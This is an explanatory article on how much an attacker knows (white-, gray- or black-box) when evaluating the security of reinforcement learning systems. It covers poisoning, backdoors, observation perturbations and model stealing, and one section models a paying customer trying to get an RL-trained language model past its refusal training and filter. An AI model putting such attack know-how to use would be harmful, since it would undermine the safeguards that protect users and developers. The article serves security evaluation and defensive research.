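# White-box, gray-box and black-box attacker knowledge in security evaluations of reinforcement learning

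## Reinforcement learning systems, attacks on them and the three knowledge levels

White-box, gray-box and black-box describe how much an attacker knows about the system under attack. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including the weights of its neural network. A gray-box attacker knows or can query some of its internal components, but not all. A black-box attacker sees only the system's external behavior. The result of a security evaluation depends on which level it assumes, because a system that withstands a black-box attacker may fail badly against someone with a copy of its weights.

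Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains software to act by rewarding its attempts. The software tries something and receives a numerical score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers have applied it to games, robots, energy management and cars.

### The parts of a reinforcement learning system

Demontis, Pintor and colleagues (2021) use a self-driving car to explain the parts of a reinforcement learning system in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving*, and this section uses the same example. The driving controller is the agent. Its environment is the street, with other cars, pedestrians and traffic lights. The state s is the set of values that describe the environment at one moment, such as the position of each vehicle and the colour of the light. The controller usually has no direct access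 to the state and instead receives an observation, such as a camera frame or a radar reading, which can be wrong because the sensor is imprecise or somebody has tampered with it. At each time step t the controller picks an action a_t, such as turning, braking or holding course. The environment then moves to a new state, and the controller receives a reward r_t, which is positive if the car got closer to its destination and negative if it hit the guardrail.

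The policy, written π, is the rule that turns observations into actions. In current systems it is usually a neural network. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas et al., 2024) defines it as a probability distribution over actions, so the same camera frame might lead a self-driving car to brake nine times out of ten and coast the other time. Even an attacker who has the whole policy may therefore be unable to predict exactly what the car will do next.

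A single reward is a poor measure of driving, since a car can gain ground at one step and crash at the next. The usual measure is the return, the sum of rewards from time t onward, often with later rewards weighted less:

R_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + … = Σ_{i≥t} γ^(i−t)·r_i

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the car receives a reward of 1 for each step of progress and −100 for a crash, with γ = 0.9. Three steps without a crash give a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. If an attacker causes a crash at the third step, the return is 1 + 0.9 − 81 = −79.1. The degradation, meaning the return without attack minus the return under attack, is 81.81. With no discounting (γ = 1), the same crash gives a degradation of 101, so a degradation figure is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also states γ.

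Traffic involves chance, so the same policy will produce different returns on different runs. The value function V^π(s) is the expected return when the agent starts in state s and follows π. The Q-function Q^π(s, a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. Training algorithms often estimate one or both. An attacker can use them too, for example to find states where Q is far higher for braking than for accelerating, because one wrong action there does a lot of harm.

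### Describing an attack

An attacker can act while the controller is still learning or after its training is finished. A training-time attack, also called poisoning, alters what the agent learns, for instance by falsifying rewards until the car learns to drive on the wrong side of the road. A test-time attack leaves the trained policy unchanged but alters its inputs, perhaps with a false radar reading or a printed sticker in view of the camera. A backdoor attack involves both stages. The attacker trains the car to behave normally except in front of a stop sign with a yellow sticker, and must later put the sticker on a real sign. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control over both training and test data.

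Besides timing, a full description states the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge, each on its own. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a review of a decade of attacks on machine learning, put all of them into one optimisation problem:

D* ∈ arg max A(D′, θ), over all D′ in Φ(D_c)

D_c is the set of inputs that the attacker starts from, and Φ(D_c) contains everything the attacker can turn them into. The function A scores how well a manipulated set D′ serves the attacker's purpose, given knowledge θ. A therefore represents the attacker's goal, Φ the capability and θ the knowledge, and an evaluator can vary one while holding the others fixed. If a test gives the attacker more knowledge and also allows larger perturbations, the evaluator cannot tell which change caused the extra damage.

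Researchers classify attackers' goals by the security property they violate. An attack on integrity makes the agent act wrongly while the system otherwise keeps running, an attack on availability keeps it from doing its job, and an attack on privacy extracts something secret, such as a copy of the policy. Degradation, the drop in the agent's return, is the natural measure when the attacker wants to minimise that return, but it can miss other goals. Luring a self-driving car to an address the attacker chose may reduce its return very little, and copying its policy by watching it drive does not reduce it at all.

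Capability is what the attacker can change: the environment, the observations, the actions, or the rewards during training. It is easy to confuse with knowledge because "access" can mean either. For example, someone who has a leaked copy of the weights but cannot alter them has knowledge, while someone who shines a laser into the agent's camera has a capability and may know nothing about the policy.

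*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies the attacker's knowledge while keeping its goal and capability fixed. The attacker always aims to minimise the victim's expected cumulative reward, and can add a perturbation δ_t to each state observation so that the policy receives s_t + δ_t. In the white-box scenario, the attacker has the policy's structure and parameters, the training algorithm and information about the environment. In the black-box scenario, the attacker cannot look inside the policy but can train a substitute in the same environment. For example, if the victim is a policy trained with the algorithm PPO to balance a pole on a moving cart, the attacker might train a substitute with a different algorithm, DQN, and build the attack on that. Other researchers would hesitate to call an attacker with free use of the environment black-box, and such disputes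 over labels are common.

### From θ to the current definitions

Biggio and Roli spelled out the attacker's knowledge as

θ = (D, X, f, w)

where D is the training data, X the feature set (the properties of an input that the system uses), f the learning algorithm together with the objective it minimises, and w the trained parameters. A perfect-knowledge, or white-box, attacker has all four. Attackers with less must work from estimates, which Biggio and Roli marked with a hat. Their typical gray-box attacker knows the features and the kind of algorithm but has neither the training data nor the parameters. This attacker collects similar data and trains a surrogate, a stand-in for the victim, which gives θ = (D̂, X, f, ŵ). If the algorithm is unknown as well, f also gets a hat. In the black-box case every component has one: θ = (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ).

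Biggio and Roli argued that even black-box attackers know something about their target, since any user of a system knows what task it performs and therefore roughly what data went into it. Their example was a malware detector that classifies programs by what they do when they run. Adding code that never executes will not change the classification, so even a black-box attacker needs some idea of which features count. Similarly, anyone on the road can see that a car carries cameras.

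The framework in *Wild Patterns* covered only supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples labeled with the right answers. Demontis and colleagues, including Biggio and Roli, extended it to reinforcement learning and listed six components that an attacker might know: the training data, the observations, the algorithm, the learned policy, the actions and the reward. A white-box attacker knows all of them, a black-box attacker knows none, and a gray-box attacker knows some, for example the observations and the reward but not the algorithm. They also classed an attacker as gray-box if it learns everything a few seconds late, when the state has already changed. The notation θ cannot represent this case because it does not record when the attacker learns something.

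A later version of the survey, *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* by Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, regroups the components into model specifics, training data, and internal parameters or values. The table lines up the three schemes, though the match between θ and the reinforcement learning components is approximate.

| θ in Biggio and Roli | Six components in Demontis and colleagues | Place in the later version by Demontis and colleagues |
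|---|---|---|
| Training data D | Training data | Training data |
| Feature set X | Observations | Type of observation: model specifics. Value at each step: internal values |
| Algorithm and objective f | Algorithm | Model specifics |
| Trained parameters w | Learned policy | Internal parameters |
| No counterpart | Actions | Type of action: model specifics. Value at each step: internal values |
| No direct counterpart | Reward | Reward function: model specifics. Value at each step: internal values |

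The new grouping is better for describing what an attacker knows. An attacker who knows that a car steers by a front camera does not necessarily have the frame that the camera is recording now, and a single entry for "observations" does not distinguish the two. The later version also changed the meaning of black-box from no knowledge of the system to no internal knowledge, so the attacker may still watch inputs and outputs, including the car's actions. This definition fits better with the point about malware detectors and with what any real attacker can do.

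NIST's voluntary guidance from March 2025 contains the current official definitions. Vassilev and colleagues there define white-box attacks as those in which the attacker has full knowledge of the machine learning system, including the training data, the model architecture and the hyperparameters (settings that the developer chooses for training). The definition includes adaptive attacks, in which the attacker also knows what defences are in place. Black-box attackers have little or no knowledge of the system, though they may have query access, the ability to submit inputs and receive the model's outputs. Gray-box attackers fall between the two. They might know the architecture but not the parameters, or the parameters but not the training data.

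NIST presents its taxonomy as covering attacks on all viable learning methods, including reinforcement learning, but its definitions of white-box, gray-box and black-box knowledge don't mention rewards, environments or observations. An evaluator who writes only "white-box in NIST's sense" therefore doesn't tell the reader whether the attacker also had the traffic simulator. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition that focuses on agentic systems, which take actions on a user's behalf. The draft still classifies attacks by goals, capabilities and knowledge. It is open for comment until 18 December, so the March 2025 text is still the latest final version.

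### Why definitions made for classifiers fit imperfectly

The definitions come from work on classifiers, which sort inputs such as emails or images into categories. Biggio and Roli could let their attacker optimise each test-time input independently, because fooling a spam filter once has no effect on the next email. A driving controller's decisions do affect later ones, since a small steering error changes where the car is a moment later and therefore what the attacker can do next. The most damaging perturbation at a given step may look harmless at that step if it only moves the car into the wrong lane before a bend. To plan a sequence of perturbations, the attacker has to know or predict the coming states, so knowledge of the environment can be as useful as knowledge of the policy. The attacker also has to compute each perturbation before the situation it targets has passed.

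It is also harder to tell whether an attack on a reinforcement learning system has succeeded than whether an attack on a classifier has. A wrong label is an error by definition, but a car that an attack causes to brake slightly early loses almost no return. Evaluations therefore need to measure the return as well as count changed actions.

The difference is even larger during training. A classifier learns from data collected beforehand, but a reinforcement learning agent usually collects its own by acting. (Offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed data set, is the exception.) A false reward distorts what the agent learns, and the distorted policy then takes the car into different situations, where the agent collects different data. How quickly this happens depends on the algorithm. On-policy methods such as PPO collect data with the same policy they are improving, while off-policy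 methods such as DQN can reuse data from a different policy. Demontis and colleagues list the type of method for each attack they survey because it influences whether poisoning takes effect immediately.

Where several agents share an environment, an attacker can leave the victim's sensors alone and control another agent, such as another car, choosing manoeuvres that cause the victim's controller to make mistakes. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which covers agents working towards a shared goal, describes white-box attacks as generally the most effective in that setting, but considers it impractical for an attacker to obtain complete knowledge of a deployed policy. Most black-box work in that setting relies on surrogates instead.

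### The claim of an upper bound

If real attackers seldom have the weights, white-box testing needs a justification other than realism. Biggio and Roli argued that it permits a worst-case evaluation and provides "empirical upper bounds on the performance degradation" that a system may suffer under attack. Demontis and colleagues later made the same claim for reinforcement learning in nearly the same words, but omitted "empirical".

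With the same capability and budget, extra knowledge cannot make an attacker's best possible attack weaker, because the attacker can ignore that knowledge and do whatever a less informed attacker would have done. If this also holds for measured results, an evaluator could run only the white-box test and treat the result as an upper limit on the damage from every other attacker. But the test measures only the attack that the evaluator managed to find, and whether the result can serve as an upper limit depends on how testers search for attacks and exactly what they let the attacker know.

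## Recording what the attacker knows, component by component

A knowledge record is a written list of what the attacker knows about each part of the system, and when. A label such as "black-box" cannot replace it, because researchers use the same label for attackers who know different things. In *Technical Report*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) gave an example from work on classifiers. One study's black-box attacker knew the full feature representation, while another's had only the raw data from which the system computes its features.

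The same researchers proposed a framework called FAIL, which Vassilev and colleagues cite in the NIST taxonomy as a way to classify gray-box attacks. The letters stand for features, algorithms, instances (the training examples) and leverage (the features that the attacker can modify). Leverage is a capability, so it belongs in a separate list. For the other three, Suciu and colleagues wrote questions that an evaluator can use almost unchanged. On features, they ask which ones the developer could keep secret and whether the attacker could get their exact values. On algorithms, they ask whether the attacker knows the type of algorithm, the training procedure and the parameters. On instances, they ask whether the attacker has all of the training set or only part, and whether that is enough to train a good model.

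The answers to these questions are often partial. For example, a commercial malware detector may combine a public architecture with private training data and use some publicly known features and some that the company does not disclose.

Suciu and colleagues also checked whether published attacks stated their assumptions, marking each dimension "yes", "omitted" or "irrelevant". For one well-known attack, they marked algorithms "yes" because the paper specified complete knowledge of the model, instances "irrelevant" because the attack does not need the training set, and features "omitted". "Irrelevant" is an acceptable entry in a knowledge record, but "omitted" is not because it leaves readers to guess what was assumed.

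### The six components

The table applies this approach to the six components that Demontis and colleagues listed for reinforcement learning. A gray-box attacker may have or lack any of them, so the gray-box column gives only a common case.

| Component | What there is to know | What an attacker can do with it | White-box | Gray-box, a common case | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The states, actions and rewards from which the agent learned | Train a surrogate on the same experience; find situations the agent rarely met | All of it | Similar data that the attacker collected | Nothing |
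| Observations | The format of the input, and its value at each step | Fit a perturbation to the actual input | Both | The format | Whatever an outsider can see |
| Algorithm | The learning method, its objective and its hyperparameters | Train a surrogate in the same way; predict the effect of poisoned data | All of it | The type of method | Nothing |
| Learned policy | The architecture and the weights | Compute gradients; predict action probabilities | Both | The architecture | Nothing beyond the policy's visible outputs |
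| Actions | The set of possible actions, and the choice at each step | Imitate the policy; check whether a perturbation worked | Both | Both | Visible behaviour |
| Reward | The reward function, and its value at each step | Train an adversary to lower it; pick the moments when a mistake costs most | Both | One or neither | At most, whether the agent succeeded |

The training data is the first of three rows that need more detail than a yes or a no. Sun, Huo and Huang (2020) point out in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* that an agent usually collects its data as it learns, so a poisoning attacker can reach only the data of the current iteration. For a training-time attack, an evaluator can enter at most "everything so far".

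Many algorithms train a value function alongside the policy, but only the policy has to run in the finished product. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, therefore assume that someone attacking a deployed agent does not have the value function. A thief who copies the policy network out of a car would not get it either. A tester who uses the value function to choose when to attack is modelling someone with access to the developer's files, so the record should list the value function separately.

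The reward can be divided in a similar way. Developers often add shaping terms to the training reward, which give small bonuses for intermediate progress and are hard for an outsider to guess. Zheng and colleagues don't give their attacker this reward. They instead use a simple indicator of whether the victim completed its task, for instance by reaching a target position, which an observer can usually see.

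### What the six components leave out

The biggest omission is the environment's dynamics, the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. An attacker may know these probabilities, have a simulator that samples from them, or have neither and learn only by watching the agent. Estimating them requires interacting with the environment, which Sun, Huo and Huang note could be unrealistically expensive in a setting such as market making, where every experiment is a trade. Often nobody knows the true dynamics. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) observes that they can be unknown even to the learning agent. No one can write down the transition probabilities of city traffic, for example, so "full knowledge" of a self-driving car can mean at most knowing the developer's simulator. The record should name that simulator and its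 version.

Query access also needs an entry. Vassilev and colleagues list it among capabilities, while Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, a study of attackers' knowledge in image classification, treat it as a limited-use source of information. Either choice works if the record states the number of queries and what each one returns. A classifier may return a label or a score for every class, while a policy may return the chosen action, the probability of each action or the Q-values. The evaluator should also say whether the attacker can submit any observation it likes. In *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* by Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019), the attacker cannot submit observations and has to learn from watching episodes of the agent at work.

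Attackers can know about defences to different degrees. Fenaux and Kerschbaum distinguish an attacker who knows the defence and its parameters, one who knows the defence but not the parameters, and one who has a list of candidates. They found that none of the 83 recent attack papers they collected used any information about defences. *Keep It Real* (2025), a paper on image classifiers, bases its labels entirely on knowledge of the defence. Its black-box attacker does not know that a defence exists but may still use the classifier's gradients. Under NIST's definitions, an attacker with those gradients would have far more than black-box access.

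Each entry should also state whether the attacker has the information before the episode, in time to use it at the current step, or only afterwards. Suppose a driving controller acts 20 times a second and the attacker needs 200 milliseconds to receive a camera frame and compute a perturbation. In that time, the controller makes four more decisions and a car travelling at 15 metres per second moves 3 metres. Demontis and colleagues reviewed four test-time attacks on driving and found it unclear, for all four, whether an attacker could compute the perturbations fast enough to harm a car in real time.

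Tables of ticks and crosses are a poor way to record periodic access. In a table comparing earlier attackers, Zhao and colleagues mark the one in a study by Behzadan and Munir as having neither the weights nor the network structure, but in their text they describe the same attacker as able to sample both periodically. An entry such as "weights, refreshed every so many steps" would have removed the contradiction.

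### Different attackers under the same label

Recording each component separately shows how much the use of "black-box" varies. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) tests two black-box attackers on policies that play Atari games. The first has the training environment, algorithm, hyperparameters and network architecture, and lacks only the random initialisation and therefore the final weights. The second has the training environment but also lacks the algorithm and hyperparameters. Demontis and colleagues mark this work as both white-box and black-box in their survey, but they define a black-box attacker as one with no knowledge of the system, which would make both of these attackers gray-box.

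In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) call their attacker white-box because it knows the victim's policy. It does not know the environment's dynamics, though it can observe the states, actions and rewards as the victim acts. Someone who reads "white-box" as "knows everything" would overestimate what this attacker knows.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) trains an adversary that needs no access to the victim's weights or gradients. The adversary runs the victim as a black box and receives −r_t whenever the victim receives r_t. Sun, Zheng and colleagues accept the description "black-box". Zheng and colleagues say the method relaxes the black-box assumption, because an outsider could not obtain the training reward. This objection is sound for a thief or a competitor but matters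 little to a developer testing its own agent, who already has the reward. The black-box attacker that Zheng and colleagues propose also needs access that many outsiders lack, since it reads the current state of the environment at every step.

Research on poisoning uses the terms in yet another way. In *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a white-box attacker knows the expected rewards and the transition dynamics. In *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the white-box attacker likewise knows the underlying decision process. The black-box attacker in that paper knows neither the process nor the agent's policy. It still sees every state, action and reward because it intercepts the communication between agent and environment, which would be a great deal of access for someone attacking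 a finished product.

The emphasis is on the environment because the weights keep changing during training, and the attacker mainly wants to predict where learning will end up. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies white-box attacks that work on any learner whose average shortfall against the best policy shrinks towards zero. The white-box attacker has to know the rewards and transitions, but not the details of the learner. The paper's black-box attacker has to estimate the environment first. In *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the black-box attacker gets its estimate by handing out rewards that make the learners explore.

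Sun, Huo and Huang use a third set of terms. They call an attacker omniscient if it knows both the learner and the environment, white-box if it knows only the learner, and black-box if it knows neither. Their white-box attacker therefore doesn't know the environment, which is the knowledge that defines a white-box attacker in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, so white-box results from the two papers concern different threats.

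### Why some attackers have no ranking

Attackers' knowledge is only partially ordered, so some attackers cannot be ranked against each other on a single scale from white to gray to black. If K_A is the set of things attacker A knows, then A knows no more than B when K_A ⊆ K_B, meaning B knows everything A knows. Suppose A knows the reward function but not the network architecture, and B knows the architecture but not the reward function. Neither set contains the other, so the two attackers have no ranking.

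The comparison by Zhao and colleagues contains a pair like this. It records whether the attacker knows the weights, the network structure, the training algorithm and the training environment. Of these, the attacker in a study by Lin and colleagues knows only the weights and the network structure, while the table marks Behzadan and Munir's attacker as knowing only the training algorithm and the training environment.

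In most pairs of attackers, each knows something the other doesn't. If each of the six components is either known or unknown, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible attackers. One is white-box, one is black-box in the strict sense of knowing nothing, and the other 62 are gray-box. The 64 attackers form 2,016 pairs, and 1,351 of these, about two-thirds, are of this kind. Adding entries for dynamics, queries, defences and timing raises that share further.

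Fenaux and Kerschbaum make the comparison more precise by asking what an attacker can work out from the information it has. They represent each piece of knowledge as an information extraction oracle, a device that takes a query and returns information. Roughly, oracle O₁ dominates oracle O₂, written O₂ ⊏ O₁, if an efficient computation can turn the output of O₁ into the output of O₂. For example, scores dominate labels because an attacker can find the label by picking the class with the highest score, but cannot recover the scores from the label alone. The exact architecture dominates a list of possible architectures that includes it. They draw these relations as Hasse diagrams, one each for knowledge of the model, the data, the training process and the defence. In each diagram, lines run upwards from each item to those that dominate it.

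If neither of two oracles dominates the other, an attacker with access to both has the combined oracle O_{A&B}(x) = [O_A(x), O_B(x)], which returns both answers. The ordering compares only outputs, so an evaluator has to consider query limits separately. A hundred queries that return action probabilities also can't be ranked against a million that return only the chosen action.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum's worked example is a well-known study of an attack called projected gradient descent, which reported two white-box and three black-box attackers. They tabulated the information that each attacker used. Both white-box attackers used the model's parameters and no training data. All three black-box attackers used the training data and the original training function. On these entries, no white-box attacker dominates any black-box one. However, the white-box attackers were arguably free to use the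 training data and did not need it, so a record should list what the attacker was allowed to know and, in a separate column, what the attack used.

Let D(K) be the largest degradation that an attacker with knowledge K can cause, with capability and budget fixed. The argument that extra knowledge cannot weaken an attacker's best attack gives D(K_A) ≤ D(K_B) when K_A ⊆ K_B, but it gives no inequality when neither set contains the other. The white-box attacker of Sun, Zheng and colleagues has the policy without the dynamics, and the black-box attackers of Huang and colleagues have the training environment without the weights. On the stated assumptions, the first attacker's best result need not be an upper bound on what the others could do. An evaluator who needs a bound on both has to test them separately or test an attacker with the combined knowledge K_A ∪ K_B.

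### A record for a driving controller

The entries depend on where the policy sits in the driving system. Demontis and colleagues divide a self-driving car into perception, which processes the sensor readings, planning, which chooses actions, and control, which carries them out. The test-time attacks they reviewed all targeted end-to-end systems, in which one model maps sensor input to driving commands. If a separate perception network sits between the camera and the policy, an attacker with only the policy's weights cannot compute how a change in the image would alter the steering.

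Suppose an attacker buys a car with separate networks, copies its software and plans to put printed patterns beside a road. Placing the patterns is a capability, so it goes in another list. The details below are invented.

| Entry | What the attacker knows | When and how |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Nothing | The manufacturer keeps its driving logs private |
| Observations | Format: three camera images and the speed. Values: an estimate | Format from the copied software; values from a roadside camera, 200 ms late |
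| Algorithm | PPO, without the hyperparameters | From a public talk by the manufacturer's engineers |
| Learned policy | Architecture and weights of the perception network and the policy; no value function | Copied in March; later updates missing |
| Actions | The full set of steering and braking commands; the choice at each step only roughly | Set from the software; choices from watching the car move |
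| Reward | Not the training reward; only whether the car leaves its lane | Visible after the event |
| Dynamics | A public driving simulator, different from the manufacturer's | Before the attack |
| Queries | Unlimited on the copy, with action probabilities; none to the moving car | Before the attack |
| Defence | A filter rejects implausible images; threshold unknown | From the manual |

This attacker is gray-box under the definitions of both Demontis and colleagues and NIST, although many researchers would call it white-box because it has the weights. The date in the policy row matters because car makers update their software regularly, so the networks on the road may no longer match the copy. For a white-box record, the evaluator would give the attacker the current weights, the training data, the training reward, the manufacturer's simulator, the filter's threshold, and each camera frame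 before the policy acts on it.

### A record for a language model trained by reinforcement learning

When a developer trains a language model by reinforcement learning, the model is the policy. The observation is the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). The reward usually comes after the answer is complete. It may come from a reward model (a second network trained on people's ratings of answers) or from a program that checks the answer, for example by testing the model's code.

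In this invented example, the attacker is a paying customer who uses the model through a web interface and wants it to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse.

| Entry | What the attacker knows | When and how |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Nothing exact; public collections of similar prompts and ratings | Before the attack |
| Observations | Every message the attacker writes; not the developer's hidden instructions | At each step |
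| Algorithm | Reinforcement learning from human ratings, without the settings | From the developer's published description |
| Learned policy | Nothing about the architecture or weights | Not available |
| Actions | Each token of the visible answer; not the hidden reasoning before it | As the answer appears |
| Reward | Not the reward model; the attacker judges success itself | After each answer |
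| Dynamics | Almost everything in a text-only conversation | Before the attack |
| Queries | 10,000 requests, which return text without probabilities | During the attack, at a price for each request |
| Defence | A filter blocks some requests; its workings unknown | Inferred from error messages |
| Model version | The name only; the developer may change the model without notice | Uncertain throughout |

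The dynamics entry is the opposite of the car's. Within an answer, the next state is the current text plus one token, which anyone can compute. Between answers, the attacker writes the next message itself. If the model can browse the web or run programs, the dynamics become uncertain again, because the attacker has to predict what a website or program will return.

This attacker can make only a limited number of queries. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) gives the same reason for limiting queries in attacks on image classifiers behind a web interface, where each query typically costs something. A result such as "the attack failed" means little unless the record states how many queries the attacker could make.

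Most evaluators would call this customer a black-box attacker, though a strict reader could object because the customer knows the type of training. The developer published that information, so it is hardly internal knowledge.

If the developer releases a language model's weights, anyone who downloads them knows the architecture and parameters, can query the model without limit, and can see the probability it assigns to every token. The training data, the reward model and any filter on the developer's service may remain secret. For a language model, "white-box" often means only that the attacker has the weights.

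Someone who rates answers for the developer sees some of the training prompts and answers and knows part of the reward, because their ratings help determine it, but may know nothing about the weights. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues note that reward signals derived from human feedback may be strategically manipulated, so evaluators have reason to consider dishonest raters. Neither the rater nor the downloader knows everything the other knows, and a test that gives the attacker the published weights does not establish a limit on what the rater could do during training.

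## Choosing which knowledge levels to test

A knowledge record can describe far more attackers than an evaluator has time to test. The choice depends on who could attack the system, what they could learn before the developer replaces the policy, and how much harm they could do. The hardest decision is whether to include an attacker who knows everything, because researchers disagree about how much weight to give that test.

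### Reasons to test with full knowledge

Security engineers distrust "security by obscurity", protection that depends on attackers not knowing how a system works. In *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, a review of attacks on classifiers and defences against them, Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019) accept for this reason that an attacker could plausibly have full knowledge of a classifier. The same reasoning applies to a policy. If a driving controller is safe only because outsiders don't have its weights, one stolen laptop could make every car that uses it vulnerable until the manufacturer trains and installs a new policy.

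A test that assumes an outside attacker does not measure what an insider or contractor could do. The engineers who trained the policy already have the weights, the reward function and the simulator, and a contractor may have most of them. Miller and colleagues mention research in which the developer outsources training to a third party who is the attacker.

Full knowledge also lets the tester adapt the attack to a defence. Miller and colleagues call an attack "reactive" if it exploits knowledge of a defence already in place, and note that quite a few published attacks have defeated defences this way. Demontis and colleagues describe a detector by Lin and colleagues that predicts the next camera frame and compares the actions the prediction would lead to with those the agent actually favours. A large mismatch suggests that someone has tampered with the frame. An attacker who knows the detector's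 threshold could try to shift a self-driving car's steering slightly at every step, staying below the threshold until the car has left its lane. A tester who didn't know about the detector would have no reason to look for that attack.

### The objection that no such attacker exists

Demontis and colleagues recommend white-box testing for worst-case evaluation but call the setting unrealistic in practice. Miller and colleagues go further and question whether every defence should have to meet what they call the "strong white box requirement", under which a new detector is acceptable only if an attacker who knows about it still cannot evade it.

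They point out that the requirement ignores false alarms. Lowering a detector's threshold catches more attacks but also flags more innocent inputs. The requirement therefore in effect demands near-perfect detection with few false alarms. This is even harder for an agent that acts continuously. A driving controller that checks 20 frames a second makes 72,000 checks an hour, so a detector that wrongly flags one frame in a thousand would raise 72 false alarms an hour. If the car pulled over each time, as Miller and colleagues suggest for a detected attack, it would be unusable.

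Miller and colleagues also argue that an attacker is less likely to know the detector than the classifier. Someone who steals a policy file doesn't necessarily get the software that monitors it. They expect supporters of the requirement to appeal to worst-case engineering analysis, and they reject that argument as specious.

A purely white-box standard would leave out results like one from their experiments, which used an attack called CW against an image classifier paired with a detector. At best, about 13% of attempts both changed the classifier's decision and escaped detection. Larger perturbations succeeded less often because the detector caught more of them. CW targets the classifier's decision without accounting for the detector, so the 13% describes an attacker with partial knowledge. An attacker who adapted to the detector might do much better, but a developer who mainly expects outsiders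 would still want to know that figure.

The usual reply is that defenders are poor judges of what attackers will find out. NIST sides with this view by classifying adaptive attacks as white-box. A detector tested only against attackers who didn't know about it has not had a white-box test in NIST's sense, even if those attackers had the policy's weights.

Black-box tests can also rest on unrealistic assumptions, so reducing the attacker's knowledge does not by itself make a test realistic. *SoK: The Pitfalls of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 papers that apply reinforcement learning to security tasks and found that 19 made wholly or partly unrealistic assumptions about deployment. Its examples include perfect knowledge of a computer network's state and unlimited queries in a black-box attack.

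Each side has a valid point, and an evaluator can usually satisfy both by testing two attackers who differ only in whether they know the defence. Suppose a driving controller earns a return of 100 without attack, 90 against an attacker who knows the policy but not the detector, and 20 against a white-box attacker who knows both. Keeping the detector secret then preserves 70 points of return, which the developer can weigh against the chance that the secret gets out. The developer needs both results, because they might discard a useful detector if they saw only the white-box result and would badly overrate it if they saw only the result for the attacker who doesn't know the detector.

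Testing weaker attackers is also useful when white-box access is available, because a white-box test can miss an attack that a less informed attacker finds. McFadden and colleagues trained agents to edit records of a malicious program's behaviour until a malware detector classified it as harmless. Some agents could see the detector's internal state and others could not. Full access did not guarantee better results, because agents can struggle to learn a task even with complete information, and random edits were already a strong baseline. The victim was a malware detector rather than a reinforcement learning agent, but the same difficulty can arise whenever the tester has to train the attacker.

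### How attackers gain knowledge over time

An attacker who starts with no internal knowledge may gain it later. The simplest way is to download the weights of a published policy, which anyone can do. If the developer trains the policy further before putting it into a product, attackers can still practise on the published version, which closely resembles the deployed one.

Attackers learn less from shared simulators, but these simulators are common. Many researchers train driving policies in CARLA, an open-source simulator that an attacker can also download. It gives the attacker an approximation of the environment's dynamics and a place to train surrogates without access to the developer's systems. The attacker learns more when the public simulator is closer to the one the developer used.

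An attacker can also copy a policy by watching it act, which researchers call model stealing or model extraction. *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2020) presented the first such attack on deep reinforcement learning. The attacker can run the agent in its normal environment and see each state and the action the agent takes, as someone who buys a robot could. The attacker can't manipulate the states or see the agent's probabilities for the actions it didn't take, and doesn't know the network's structure, its weights, the training algorithm or the hyperparameters.

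The attack first identifies the family of algorithm used to train the victim. Different algorithms produce policies that behave differently on the same task, so an imitation based on the wrong algorithm may not behave like the victim. Chen and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network, which is designed for sequences, to recognise the family from the order and timing of a policy's actions. To give the network varied examples, they ran each policy in environments started from different random seeds.

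The attacker then trains a copy of the victim with an algorithm from that family, using generative adversarial imitation learning. One network imitates the victim while a second is trained to distinguish the imitation's behaviour from the victim's. As the second network improves, the first has to match the victim more closely.

Chen and colleagues define success by two conditions. If a_i* is the victim's action in state s_i and a_i is the copy's, then over an episode of T steps the copy must satisfy

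|E[Σ r(s_i, a_i*)] − E[Σ r(s_i, a_i)]| ≤ δ

E[d({a_1*, …, a_T*}, {a_1, …, a_T})] ≤ ξ

The first condition is accuracy, which requires the copy to earn nearly the same reward as the victim. The second is fidelity, which requires the copy to choose nearly the same actions, including the victim's mistakes, with d measuring the distance between the two policies' action distributions. Accuracy is enough for an attacker who wants a free product, but one who plans to attack the original needs fidelity because the aim is to find inputs on which the original fails.

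Chen and colleagues report that an attacker can copy a policy with 100% accuracy and 97% fidelity across various tasks and algorithms. Using the copy also made adversarial attacks on the original significantly more successful. However, both measures compare the policies on the same sequence of states. In a real environment, one different action can lead to different states, so an evaluator who uses a stolen copy should also run it on its own and check whether it still behaves like the original.

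The copy does not make the attacker white-box. Chen and colleagues did not try to recover the exact weights, since different weights can produce the same outputs. In a knowledge record, the algorithm entry changes from "nothing" to "family identified", and the policy entry to "an approximate copy".

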